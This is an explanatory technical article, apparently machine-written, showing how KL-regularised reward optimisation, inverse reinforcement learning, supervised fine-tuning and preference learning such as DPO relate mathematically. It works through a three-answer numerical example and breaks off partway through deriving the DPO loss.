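# How regularisation, inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning relate in policy optimisation

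## Policies, rewards and the three methods

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy optimisation adjusts this rule so that the actions earn a higher score, called the reward. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. After a model first learns to predict raw text, developers use policy optimisation to train it to answer questions and follow instructions.

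Regularisation takes a reward as given and subtracts a penalty when the policy differs from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before the current stage of training. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from examples of good behaviour and infers a reward that would explain them. Preference learning infers a reward, or a policy, from judgements about which of two outputs is better.

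Researchers keep finding that one of these methods is a form of another, although they seem to address different problems. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that the objective of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the likelihood of demonstrated outputs, is a special case of an IRL algorithm. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also count the main preference-learning methods as IRL. Whether the field has three methods or one method in three notations depends on what counts as "the same", which is hard to discuss usefully without exact definitions.

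### Policies and rewards in a language model

In the textbook setting, an agent in state s picks an action a with probability π(a|s), receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. It tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

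Text generation fits the same framework, as Sun and van der Schaar explain. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so it is deterministic and doesn't have to be learned. For example, from "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is". The reward, however, is not given. A thermostat's designer can write down what a good temperature is, but no simple formula scores how helpful an answer is, so developers have to build the reward from data such as demonstrations and comparisons.

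One can treat each token as an action, or treat the whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action with a single reward at the end. The whole-answer version is usually called a bandit problem. It is the standard set-up in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then optimises a policy against it. The two versions are connected because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. The connection is imperfect in practice because, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q*, RLHF learns its reward as if each answer were one action but then optimises the policy token by token. Whole answers are still enough for most of the algebra.

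The numbers from here on come from a small example with one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy π_ref gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The most likely answer under π_ref therefore has the lowest reward, and the policy's expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7.

### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

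H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer. With three answers, it is highest, at log 3 = 1.099, when all three are equally likely. The reference policy in the example has entropy 1.030, so it is close to evenly spread.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. If a policy π always answers C, then KL(π‖π_ref) = log(1/0.2) = 1.609, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because the reference policy gives A probability 0.5 and π gives it zero.

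KL(π‖π_ref), with the trained policy first, is called the reverse KL here, though some papers call it "forward". According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL penalises the policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference, while forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), penalises it for giving too little probability to outputs that the reference supports. Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026), from the course that accompanies the textbook, shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising the forward KL from the data to the policy, because the samples come from the data. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, because the samples come from the policy.

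Entropy and reverse KL are closely related. Expanding the logarithm gives

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting a KL penalty is the same thing as adding an entropy bonus and paying the policy an extra reward of β log π_ref(y) for each answer. Rafailov and colleagues write the RLHF objective in exactly this form in the 2024 paper. This identity is the source of the claim that a penalty is "really" a reward.

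### What goes into each method and what comes out

KL-regularised policy optimisation needs a reward, a reference policy and a value for β. It returns a policy, the one that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this recipe to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by training it on the modified reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The penalty serves three purposes: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy where the learned reward is still valid, and in the paper's style tasks it was part of the task itself, because humans judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Training on this penalised reward is the last step of the classic pipeline, but Lambert reports in the lecture that some 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those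 of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty to a reference policy.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Anyone who wants a policy must then optimise against the inferred reward. A well-known problem is that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) offers a partial solution. The simplest example of the problem is a constant reward, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

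*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) applies a regulariser to the learner's policy to rule out constant rewards. In the running example, an agent with a constant reward and a KL penalty for deviating from π_ref would have no reason to deviate, so it would answer C 20% of the time. An agent that answers C more than half the time must therefore have a reward that isn't constant.

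In language models, IRL has been the least common of the three. Demonstrations are usually used for SFT, which Sun and van der Schaar identify with behaviour cloning, where the model copies actions without first inferring a reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) reports that early attempts at IRL for text used recurrent networks and small pretrained models. Interest has since revived. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own samples, using a handful of features of each response. They then use this learned reward to rerank outputs and to run reinforcement learning. It improved both base models and models already trained with SFT on demonstrations, which suggests that SFT had not captured everything useful in the demonstrations.

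Preference learning takes comparisons. Its output is either an explicit reward model, which scores an answer, or a policy fitted to the comparisons directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Comparisons are popular for a mundane reason: Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. To get from comparisons to numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function σ of the difference in reward:

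P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

In the example, people prefer C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Fitting a reward model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The preference probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

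OpenAI's InstructGPT shows how each kind of data is traditionally used. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then fitted a reward model to rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they optimised the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training recipes have since become much longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common 2026 pattern in which developers run SFT, train several specialist models with more SFT and heavy reinforcement learning, and then distil the specialists into one model.

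### The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty

The objective J(π) has an exact solution, and nearly every equivalence between the three methods depends on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this solution in four steps in an appendix.

Start by writing the penalty out in full:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

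−J(π)/β = Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

−J(π)/β = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it is not a probability distribution. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) be its sum, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

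Replacing the denominator by Z π*(y) and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π*, the soft-optimal policy for this reward, is the unique best policy, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

With β = 1 the example works out as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
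| r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| exp(r) | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 |
| π_ref × exp(r) | 0.5 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| π* (the row above over Z = 2.793) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| log(π*/π_ref) | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

π* has a higher net reward than either staying at π_ref or always answering C. Staying at π_ref gives a reward of 0.7 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.609, for a net of 0.391, which is worse than staying at π_ref. The soft-optimal policy π* gives a reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, for a net of 1.027, which equals log Z, as it should.

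A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, π_ref. At β = 5 the policy stays close to π_ref, at (0.429, 0.315, 0.256), while at β = 0.5 it moves to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). An answer with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability for every positive β, because the formula only rescales the reference probabilities. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior.

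The optimal policy also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the optimum under a forward KL penalty is π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, λ is about 2.353 and the policy is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), which is modestly different from the reverse KL result. Because this formula has no exponential, solving it for the reward gives no logarithm, so the results built on log-ratios depend on using the reverse KL.

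Training is still not trivial, because the derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, whereas a neural network is limited by its parameters and training. Z is also hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 continuations. They could only estimate how well the optimal policy would do, by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β).

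### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and solving for r turns the formula around:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Someone who knows the reference policy, the soft-optimal policy and β can therefore calculate every term of the reward except the last, because Z depends on the rewards themselves. But Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the table, the log-ratios for B and A differ by −0.027 − (−1.027) = 1, and those for C and A by 2, which are the true differences in reward. The log-ratios do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, because rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would have produced the same policy and log-ratios.

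The Bradley-Terry model also depends only on differences between rewards, so the log-ratios can replace the rewards and give the same prediction: σ(0.973 − (−1.027)) = σ(2) = 0.881. Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on this property in 2023, and β log(π/π_ref) has since been called the policy's implicit reward.

For token-by-token decisions the formula needs one adjustment, because a token's worth lies mostly in what it leads to. The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, with the entropy or KL terms included. The soft value V(s) is the same quantity from the state s, before any choice of action. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues in 2024, where Q also contains the term β log π_ref(a|s),

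π*(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ), with V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

With only one step, this reduces to the earlier formula. In the example, Q = (−0.693, −0.204, 0.391) and V = β log Z = 1.027, so the probability of answer C is exp(0.391 − 1.027) = 0.529, as before.

### What "special case" could mean

A proof that one method is a special case of another can mean any of three things, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

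The weakest claim, **same optimum**, is that a single policy maximises both objectives, given unlimited data and no restriction on the policy's form. The derivation above proves a claim of this kind by showing that maximising the penalised reward and minimising KL(π‖π*) are the same problem.

Another possible claim is that two methods use the **same information**. Suppose an expert answers according to π*. A long enough record of the expert's answers reveals the probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and anyone who also knows π_ref and β can work out that C is worth 2 more than A. A long enough record of comparisons, in which C beats A 88.1% of the time, reveals the same difference, but the two calculations rely on different facts. Using the expert's answers requires knowing what the expert would have done with no reward at all, while using comparisons does not require π_ref but assumes that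 people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

The claim that matters most to a developer is **same result in training**, which means that both methods produce the same model with real data, real networks and a limited number of steps. Having the same optimum in theory does not guarantee this. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the estimated optimum for a known reward and found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, though more training largely closed it.

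DPO and RLHF share an optimum under the Bradley-Terry model and can learn from the same comparison data. Even so, Sun and van der Schaar cite studies in which RLHF with an explicit reward model outperforms DPO when PPO is properly tuned.

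## Inverse reinforcement learning as imitation with a penalty

Unlike the other two methods, IRL produces a reward instead of a policy. But Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inferring a reward and then optimising a policy against it is equivalent to choosing, in a single step, a policy that imitates the expert, with a penalty for behaving differently. This result is the first half of the argument that the three methods are really one, and it depends on an earlier correction to IRL.

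### Why a constant reward explains everything

Suppose an expert answers the prompt from the running example many times, giving A, B and C with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reference policy has the same probabilities, as it would if developers had trained it on this expert's answers. What reward was the expert maximising?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell looked for every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. In the example, only the uninformative constant reward qualifies, because a reward maximiser would never give an answer worth less than another.

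One early response was to match features instead of rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a learner whose average features equal the expert's earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. But many different policies can match the expert's averages. Suppose the only feature is length, and answers A, B and C are one, two and three sentences long. The expert averages 1.7 sentences, but so does a policy that answers A 65% of the time and C 35% of the time.

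Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match. To find it, maximise

−Σ p(y) log p(y) + θ ( Σ p(y) f(y) − f_E ) + μ ( Σ p(y) − 1 )

where f(y) is the feature, f_E is its average in the demonstrations, and θ and μ are Lagrange multipliers that enforce the two constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives log p(y) = θ f(y) + constant, so

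p(y) = exp( θ f(y) ) / Z

This is the soft-optimal policy for the reward θ f(y), with an entropy bonus and β = 1. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the multipliers that enforce the matching constraint are the weights of a reward function. In the length example, θ is −0.466, so each extra sentence lowers the reward by 0.466, and the policy is (0.495, 0.310, 0.195). This is close to the expert's policy but not identical, since length alone does not explain everything about the expert's choices.

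If every answer has its own feature, the constraint forces p to equal the demonstrated frequencies, and the inferred reward is their logarithm:

r = (log 0.5, log 0.3, log 0.2) = (−0.693, −1.204, −1.609)

plus any constant. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would predict each answer a third of the time. The inferred reward ranks A highest, unlike the rewards 0, 1 and 2 introduced earlier, simply because this expert favours A.

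Fitting the reward weights this way is also maximum likelihood estimation. Ziebart and colleagues show that the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the model's, so it is zero exactly when the two match. This connection between IRL and likelihood is also used in the argument about SFT.

For tasks with several steps, it matters that the method assigns probabilities to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. A model that chooses each turn by the best route still available after that turn would give 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. The soft value corrects this because a turn that leads to two equally good routes has a soft value log 2 higher than a turn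 that leads to one, so it receives two thirds of the probability.

The difference was measurable but small in their main experiment, which used over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On average, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.7% for the best version of the turn-by-turn model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

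When actions have random outcomes, maximising the entropy of whole paths favours risky actions simply because their outcomes are more uncertain. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. In text generation, where transitions are deterministic, the two entropies are the same.

### From an inferred reward to a penalty

Ho and Ermon's result is about occupancy measures. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is how often a policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the task discounts future rewards. The running example has only one state, so its occupancy measure is the list of answer probabilities. A policy's expected reward is Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a).

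Ho and Ermon allow the reward to be any function of state and action, but they subtract a convex regulariser ψ(r), which is large for rewards that the designer wants to discourage. IRL then chooses r to maximise

Σ ρ_E r − max over π of [ Σ ρ_π r + H(π) ] − ψ(r)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The first term is the expert's reward, and the second is the most that any policy could earn, including its entropy bonus. A good explanation of the expert is thus a reward under which few policies do much better. The reinforcement learning step afterwards finds the policy that attains the inner maximum.

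Both steps involve the same function,

L(π, r) = Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − H(π) − ψ(r)

which IRL minimises over policies and maximises over rewards. L is concave in r. It is also convex in ρ_π, because entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The minimax theorem then allows the two operations to change places. After the swap, the inner problem is to find the best reward for a fixed policy:

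max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ] = ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π)

The right-hand side is the convex conjugate of ψ, which is defined as this maximum. The reward has now dropped out, and what remains is a problem about policies alone:

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

Because the entropy is strictly concave, only one policy solves this problem, and it is the policy that reinforcement learning would find from the inferred reward. Ho and Ermon use costs, which are negative rewards, so their version has ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

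A squared penalty on the reward shows the equivalence in numbers. Let ψ(r) = α Σ ρ_E r² with α = 1/4. For a fixed policy, the best reward is 2(ρ_E − ρ_π)/ρ_E, which is positive for answers that the learner gives too rarely and negative for answers it gives too often. Substituting it back gives

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)² / ρ_E

which is the chi-squared divergence. Minimising this minus the entropy produces the policy (0.444, 0.317, 0.239), and the reward at that point is (0.225, −0.112, −0.393). Now go the other way and start from the reward. The soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(r), which works out to (0.444, 0.317, 0.239) again.

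This policy differs slightly from the expert's because the squared penalty shrinks the difference in reward between A and C from 0.916 to 0.618, and the entropy bonus then moves the policy closer to equal probabilities.

Swapping the two operations requires the convexity described above, which neural networks do not provide. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result and makes the swap only when the reward can be any function. For real networks, the duality indicates what an algorithm is meant to achieve but does not guarantee that training will achieve it.

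### Limiting the reward fixes the penalty

Different choices of ψ give different measures of distance from the expert. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) matches several common restrictions on rewards to well-known distances. The last column below shows these distances for a learner that always answers C.

| Limit on the reward | Penalty on leaving the expert | Penalty for always answering C |
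|---|---|---|
| None (ψ constant) | Infinite unless ρ_π = ρ_E | Infinite |
| Size at most R | 2R × total variation distance | 1.6 with R = 1 |
| Squared penalty αr², averaged over the expert's actions | Chi-squared divergence / 4α | 4.0 with α = 1/4 |
| Ho and Ermon's GAIL regulariser | Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a constant | 0.846 |

Restricting which rewards are permitted determines the penalty for departing from the expert. The conjugate ψ* measures how far the expert's expected reward can exceed the learner's under a permitted reward, so the penalty is zero if every permitted reward gives the two the same expected value. A reward that depends only on length, for example, cannot distinguish the expert from the policy that answers A 65% of the time and C 35%. Ho and Ermon use this to explain why older methods with a few hand-designed features often failed to imitate the expert: the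 features could not express a reward that accounted for the expert's behaviour.

Placing no limit on the reward leads to exact matching, which works badly with finite data. If an expert gives A three times and B twice, exact matching assigns C a reward of minus infinity only because the expert has not given it yet. In a large environment, this happens to almost every state-action pair.

Ho and Ermon's compromise is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier D to estimate the probability that an action came from the learner rather than the expert, and trains the learner on the reward −log D. Suppose the learner follows the soft-optimal policy from the earlier table, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The ideal classifier outputs 0.26 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.73 for C, so the rewards are 1.33, 0.71 and 0.32, and the learner shifts probability towards A.

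On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching problem.

Once GAIL's learner matches the expert, however, the ideal classifier outputs one half everywhere, so the reward, −log D, is 0.693 for every answer. This constant reward is the same degenerate explanation that maximum-entropy IRL removed. The entropy bonus would prevent this, but Ho and Ermon turned it off for every task except the reaching problem. In this form, GAIL works well for obtaining a policy but poorly for inferring what the expert wanted.

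A related method, adversarial IRL, avoids the problem by giving the classifier the form σ(r − log π), where r is a learned reward. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the classifier outputs one half, so r equals log π, which is then the logarithm of the expert's probabilities.

The choice of ψ still matters in newer work. The chi-squared penalty above is still infinite for an answer that never appears in the demonstrations, because ρ_E is in the denominator. *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) describes a 2023 method called LSIQ that measures the chi-squared divergence from the expert to a mixture of expert and learner. The mixture includes everything the learner does, so the penalty stays finite. *RIZE*'s own method pulls rewards towards two adjustable targets instead of zero, one for the expert's actions and one for the learner's. With three demonstrations, it was the only method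 tested that reached expert level on the humanoid task, but it also changed how the value function was learned, so the new regulariser may not account for all of the improvement.

### Other penalties in place of entropy

So far ψ has varied and the entropy bonus has stayed the same. Jeon and colleagues instead replace negative entropy with any strongly convex function Ω of the policy.

In the entropy case, the inferred reward is log π_E, where π_E is the expert's policy. Adding the entropy bonus to the expected value of this reward gives −KL(π‖π_E), by the same identity that splits a KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a reward. Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward therefore maximises J(π) with r = 0, β = 1 and π_ref = π_E, which is exactly a reverse KL penalty with the expert as the reference policy and no task reward.

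For a general Ω, the learner maximises Σ π(y) r(y) − Ω(π). At the optimum, the reward of each answer equals the derivative of Ω with respect to that answer's probability, plus a constant. Taking the derivative at the expert's policy therefore gives a reward for which that policy is optimal. (In longer tasks the constant must be chosen correctly in every state, and Jeon and colleagues derive a formula for it.) The resulting penalty is the Bregman divergence of Ω, which is the amount by which Ω at the learner's policy exceeds the linear approximation to Ω taken at the expert's policy. For negative entropy, this is the reverse KL.

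One alternative is Tsallis entropy, which in its simplest form corresponds to Ω(π) = ½ Σ π(y)² − ½. The derivative is π(y), so the inferred reward for each answer is its probability, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), up to a constant. The penalty is half the squared distance between the two policies. For a learner that always answers C, the penalty is 0.49, compared with 1.609 under reverse KL.

The same demonstrations thus imply that A is better than C by 0.916 under Shannon entropy and by 0.3 under Tsallis entropy. Each number depends not only on the expert's behaviour but also on an assumption about how the expert trades reward against randomness. We cannot test that assumption from the frequencies in this one-step example, because both entropies fit them perfectly.

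### Replacing the reward with a Q-function

Running IRL as described takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. GAIL avoids this by updating a policy and a classifier in turn, but this two-player training is often unstable. IQ-Learn learns only one function, the soft Q-function.

The soft Q-function is normally calculated from the reward. Garg and colleagues run the calculation backwards:

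r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′)

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, and V(s′) is replaced by its average if the next state is random. They prove that, for a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward and every reward to exactly one Q-function, so searching over Q-functions loses nothing. The gain is that the best policy for a given Q is already known: with β = 1, log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

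Both the reward and the policy are now functions of Q, and the two-player problem becomes a single maximisation:

J(Q) = E_expert [ Σ γ^t φ( Q(s_t, a_t) − γ V(s_{t+1}) ) ] − E[ V(s_0) ]

The function φ encodes the reward regulariser. With no regulariser, φ(x) = x, and with the squared penalty, φ(x) = x − αx². The objective is concave in Q, so every local maximum is global, though this may not hold when a neural network represents Q.

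With a single demonstration of the humanoid task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On a hopping task, the rewards recovered from Q had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. The main drawback is that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they may not transfer to an environment with different dynamics. This matters less for text, where the dynamics are always the same.

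### Supervised fine-tuning as a special case

SFT has no reward in its objective, but Li and colleagues prove that it is IQ-Learn under particular settings. They treat the model's logits, the raw scores it turns into token probabilities, as Q-values.

Take one demonstration with H tokens, no discount and φ(x) = x. Its contribution to J(Q) is

Σ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ] − V(s_0)

Add and subtract V(s_t) inside the sum:

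Σ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ] + Σ [ V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ] − V(s_0)

The first sum is Σ log π(a_t|s_t), from the formula for the policy. Each intermediate value in the second sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to V(s_0) − V(s_H). The value at the end of the text, V(s_H), is zero, and V(s_0) cancels with the last term. This leaves the log-probability of the demonstration, which SFT maximises.

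For example, suppose the expert's first token is either A or the start of another answer, with probability 0.5 each. In the second case, the next token makes the answer B or C, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The overall frequencies of A, B and C are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all of the reward is on the final token, finishing with B earns −1.204 and finishing with C earns −1.609. The soft value is log(0.3 + 0.2) = −0.693 after the first token that B and C share, and log(0.5 + 0.5) = 0 at the prompt.

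For answer B, the two token log-probabilities, −0.693 and −0.511, sum to the total reward of −1.204. The intermediate value of −0.693 moves some of the reward from the second token to the first without changing the sum. This is potential shaping, which adds the difference in a state function between successive states to each token's reward and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. SFT determines token rewards only up to such shifts.

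Li and colleagues state three conditions for the equivalence:

- There is no discount (γ = 1).
- The next state is certain, as it is in text generation.
- The conjugate is linear, which means φ(x) = x and no regulariser on the reward.

The first two matter less than they seem to, because Garg and colleagues prove a version of the cancellation that holds on average for any discount and any dynamics. With a discount, J(Q) becomes a weighted log-likelihood in which later tokens count for less. At γ = 0.99, the 500th token would count for under 1% as much as the first. Setting γ = 1 weights all tokens equally, as ordinary SFT does, and the cancellation is exact for each demonstration if the next state is certain.

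*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) restates a more general identity. For any reward, the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy equals the expert's expected reward minus the soft value at the start. On this view, IQ-Learn is maximum likelihood with a regulariser.

The third condition therefore does the real work, and it gives away a good deal. With the squared penalty the same cancellation leaves

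J(Q) = E_expert [ Σ log π(a_t|s_t) − α Σ r(s_t, a_t)² ]

which is the SFT objective minus a penalty on large token rewards. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar formula by another route and describes IRL as maximum likelihood plus a term that ties the log-probability of each action to the change in value between states. That term is what IRL adds to SFT, and the theorem holds only when it is absent.

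This version of IQ-Learn is the same method as SFT. Their objectives are equal for every Q, not just at the optimum, so they have the same gradients and would train the same network in the same way. The theorem shows that an SFT model's logits can be read as the Q-function of some reward that explains the demonstrations. But it gives no reason to expect SFT to match GAIL or regularised IQ-Learn on limited data, where the regulariser affects the result.

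It also doesn't make the inferred reward reliable. Li and colleagues argue that a reward recovered from an SFT model can be more stable than the policy itself, citing a bound on the reward error in terms of the policy error. But the bound requires a strongly convex ψ, and the equivalence with SFT requires no ψ at all, so the two results never apply to the same model. The proof of the bound also assumes that the optimal policy matches the expert exactly, which it did not under the squared penalty in the example above. Without a regulariser, a small error in the policy can mean a large error in the reward. If an SFT model gives C a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the probability is off by 0.18, but the inferred reward log π is off by log 10, or 2.3.

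## Preference learning as reward inference inside a policy

SFT amounts to inferring a reward from demonstrations and storing it in the policy's logits. DPO does much the same with comparisons. If both interpretations are right, IRL and preference learning differ mainly in the data they use. The argument for this starts with a model of how people choose.

### One model of choice for demonstrations and comparisons

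Preference elicitation is the problem in statistical decision theory of working out what someone prefers, and by how much. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated IRL as a version of this problem in which choices have delayed consequences. They assumed that an agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(η Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function and η measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. Because this model allows for mistakes, a learner that recovers the reward can outperform the agent it observed, and in their experiments it did.

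Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied the same idea to many kinds of human feedback. In their model, a person picks option c from a set of options with probability

P(c) = exp( r(c)/β ) / Σ exp( r(c′)/β )

where the sum runs over the whole set. Here β measures how noisily the person chooses (the paper uses its reciprocal). For a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown. For a comparison, they are just the two behaviours on offer.

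With the example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, a demonstrator gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Someone choosing only between A and C picks C with probability 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090) = 0.881, which is the Bradley-Terry probability from before. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore the demonstration model restricted to two options.

The exponential form can be justified in a similar way to maximum-entropy IRL. If all we know is that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some average amount, the formula above is the most random way of choosing that fits. The demonstrator in the example earns 1.575 on average, 0.425 short of the maximum.

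The model also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off is choosing to make it stay where it is over letting it carry on, which is evidence that staying put was better. If the choices are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so a learner can fit one reward to demonstrations, comparisons and shutdowns together. In simulations where the learner could request either demonstrations or comparisons, Jeon, Milli and Dragan found that demonstrations were more informative at the start and comparisons were better for later refinement. InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second, although its first stage produced a policy and not an explicit reward.

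One weakness of demonstrations is that nobody observes which options the demonstrator considered. Suppose answer B never occurs to the demonstrator, who gives A 11.9% of the time and C 88.1%. A learner that assumes B was an option will infer that B has a reward of minus infinity. Comparisons avoid this problem because the options are explicit.

The model also leaves out the reference policy. A demonstrator who follows the soft-optimal policy with a KL penalty, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), gives C only about three times as often as A. Fitting the choice model to these demonstrations would give a reward difference of 1.08 instead of 2, because the demonstrator's prior habit of answering A would be counted as reward for A. Demonstrations and comparisons are evidence about the same reward only if the learner accounts for such habits. DPO accounts for them by including the reference policy in its formula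 for the reward.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Take a comparison in which someone preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, and substitute the reward of a soft-optimal policy, β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, into the Bradley-Terry model. The two copies of β log Z cancel because both answers respond to the same prompt:

P(y_w preferred) = σ( β log( π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

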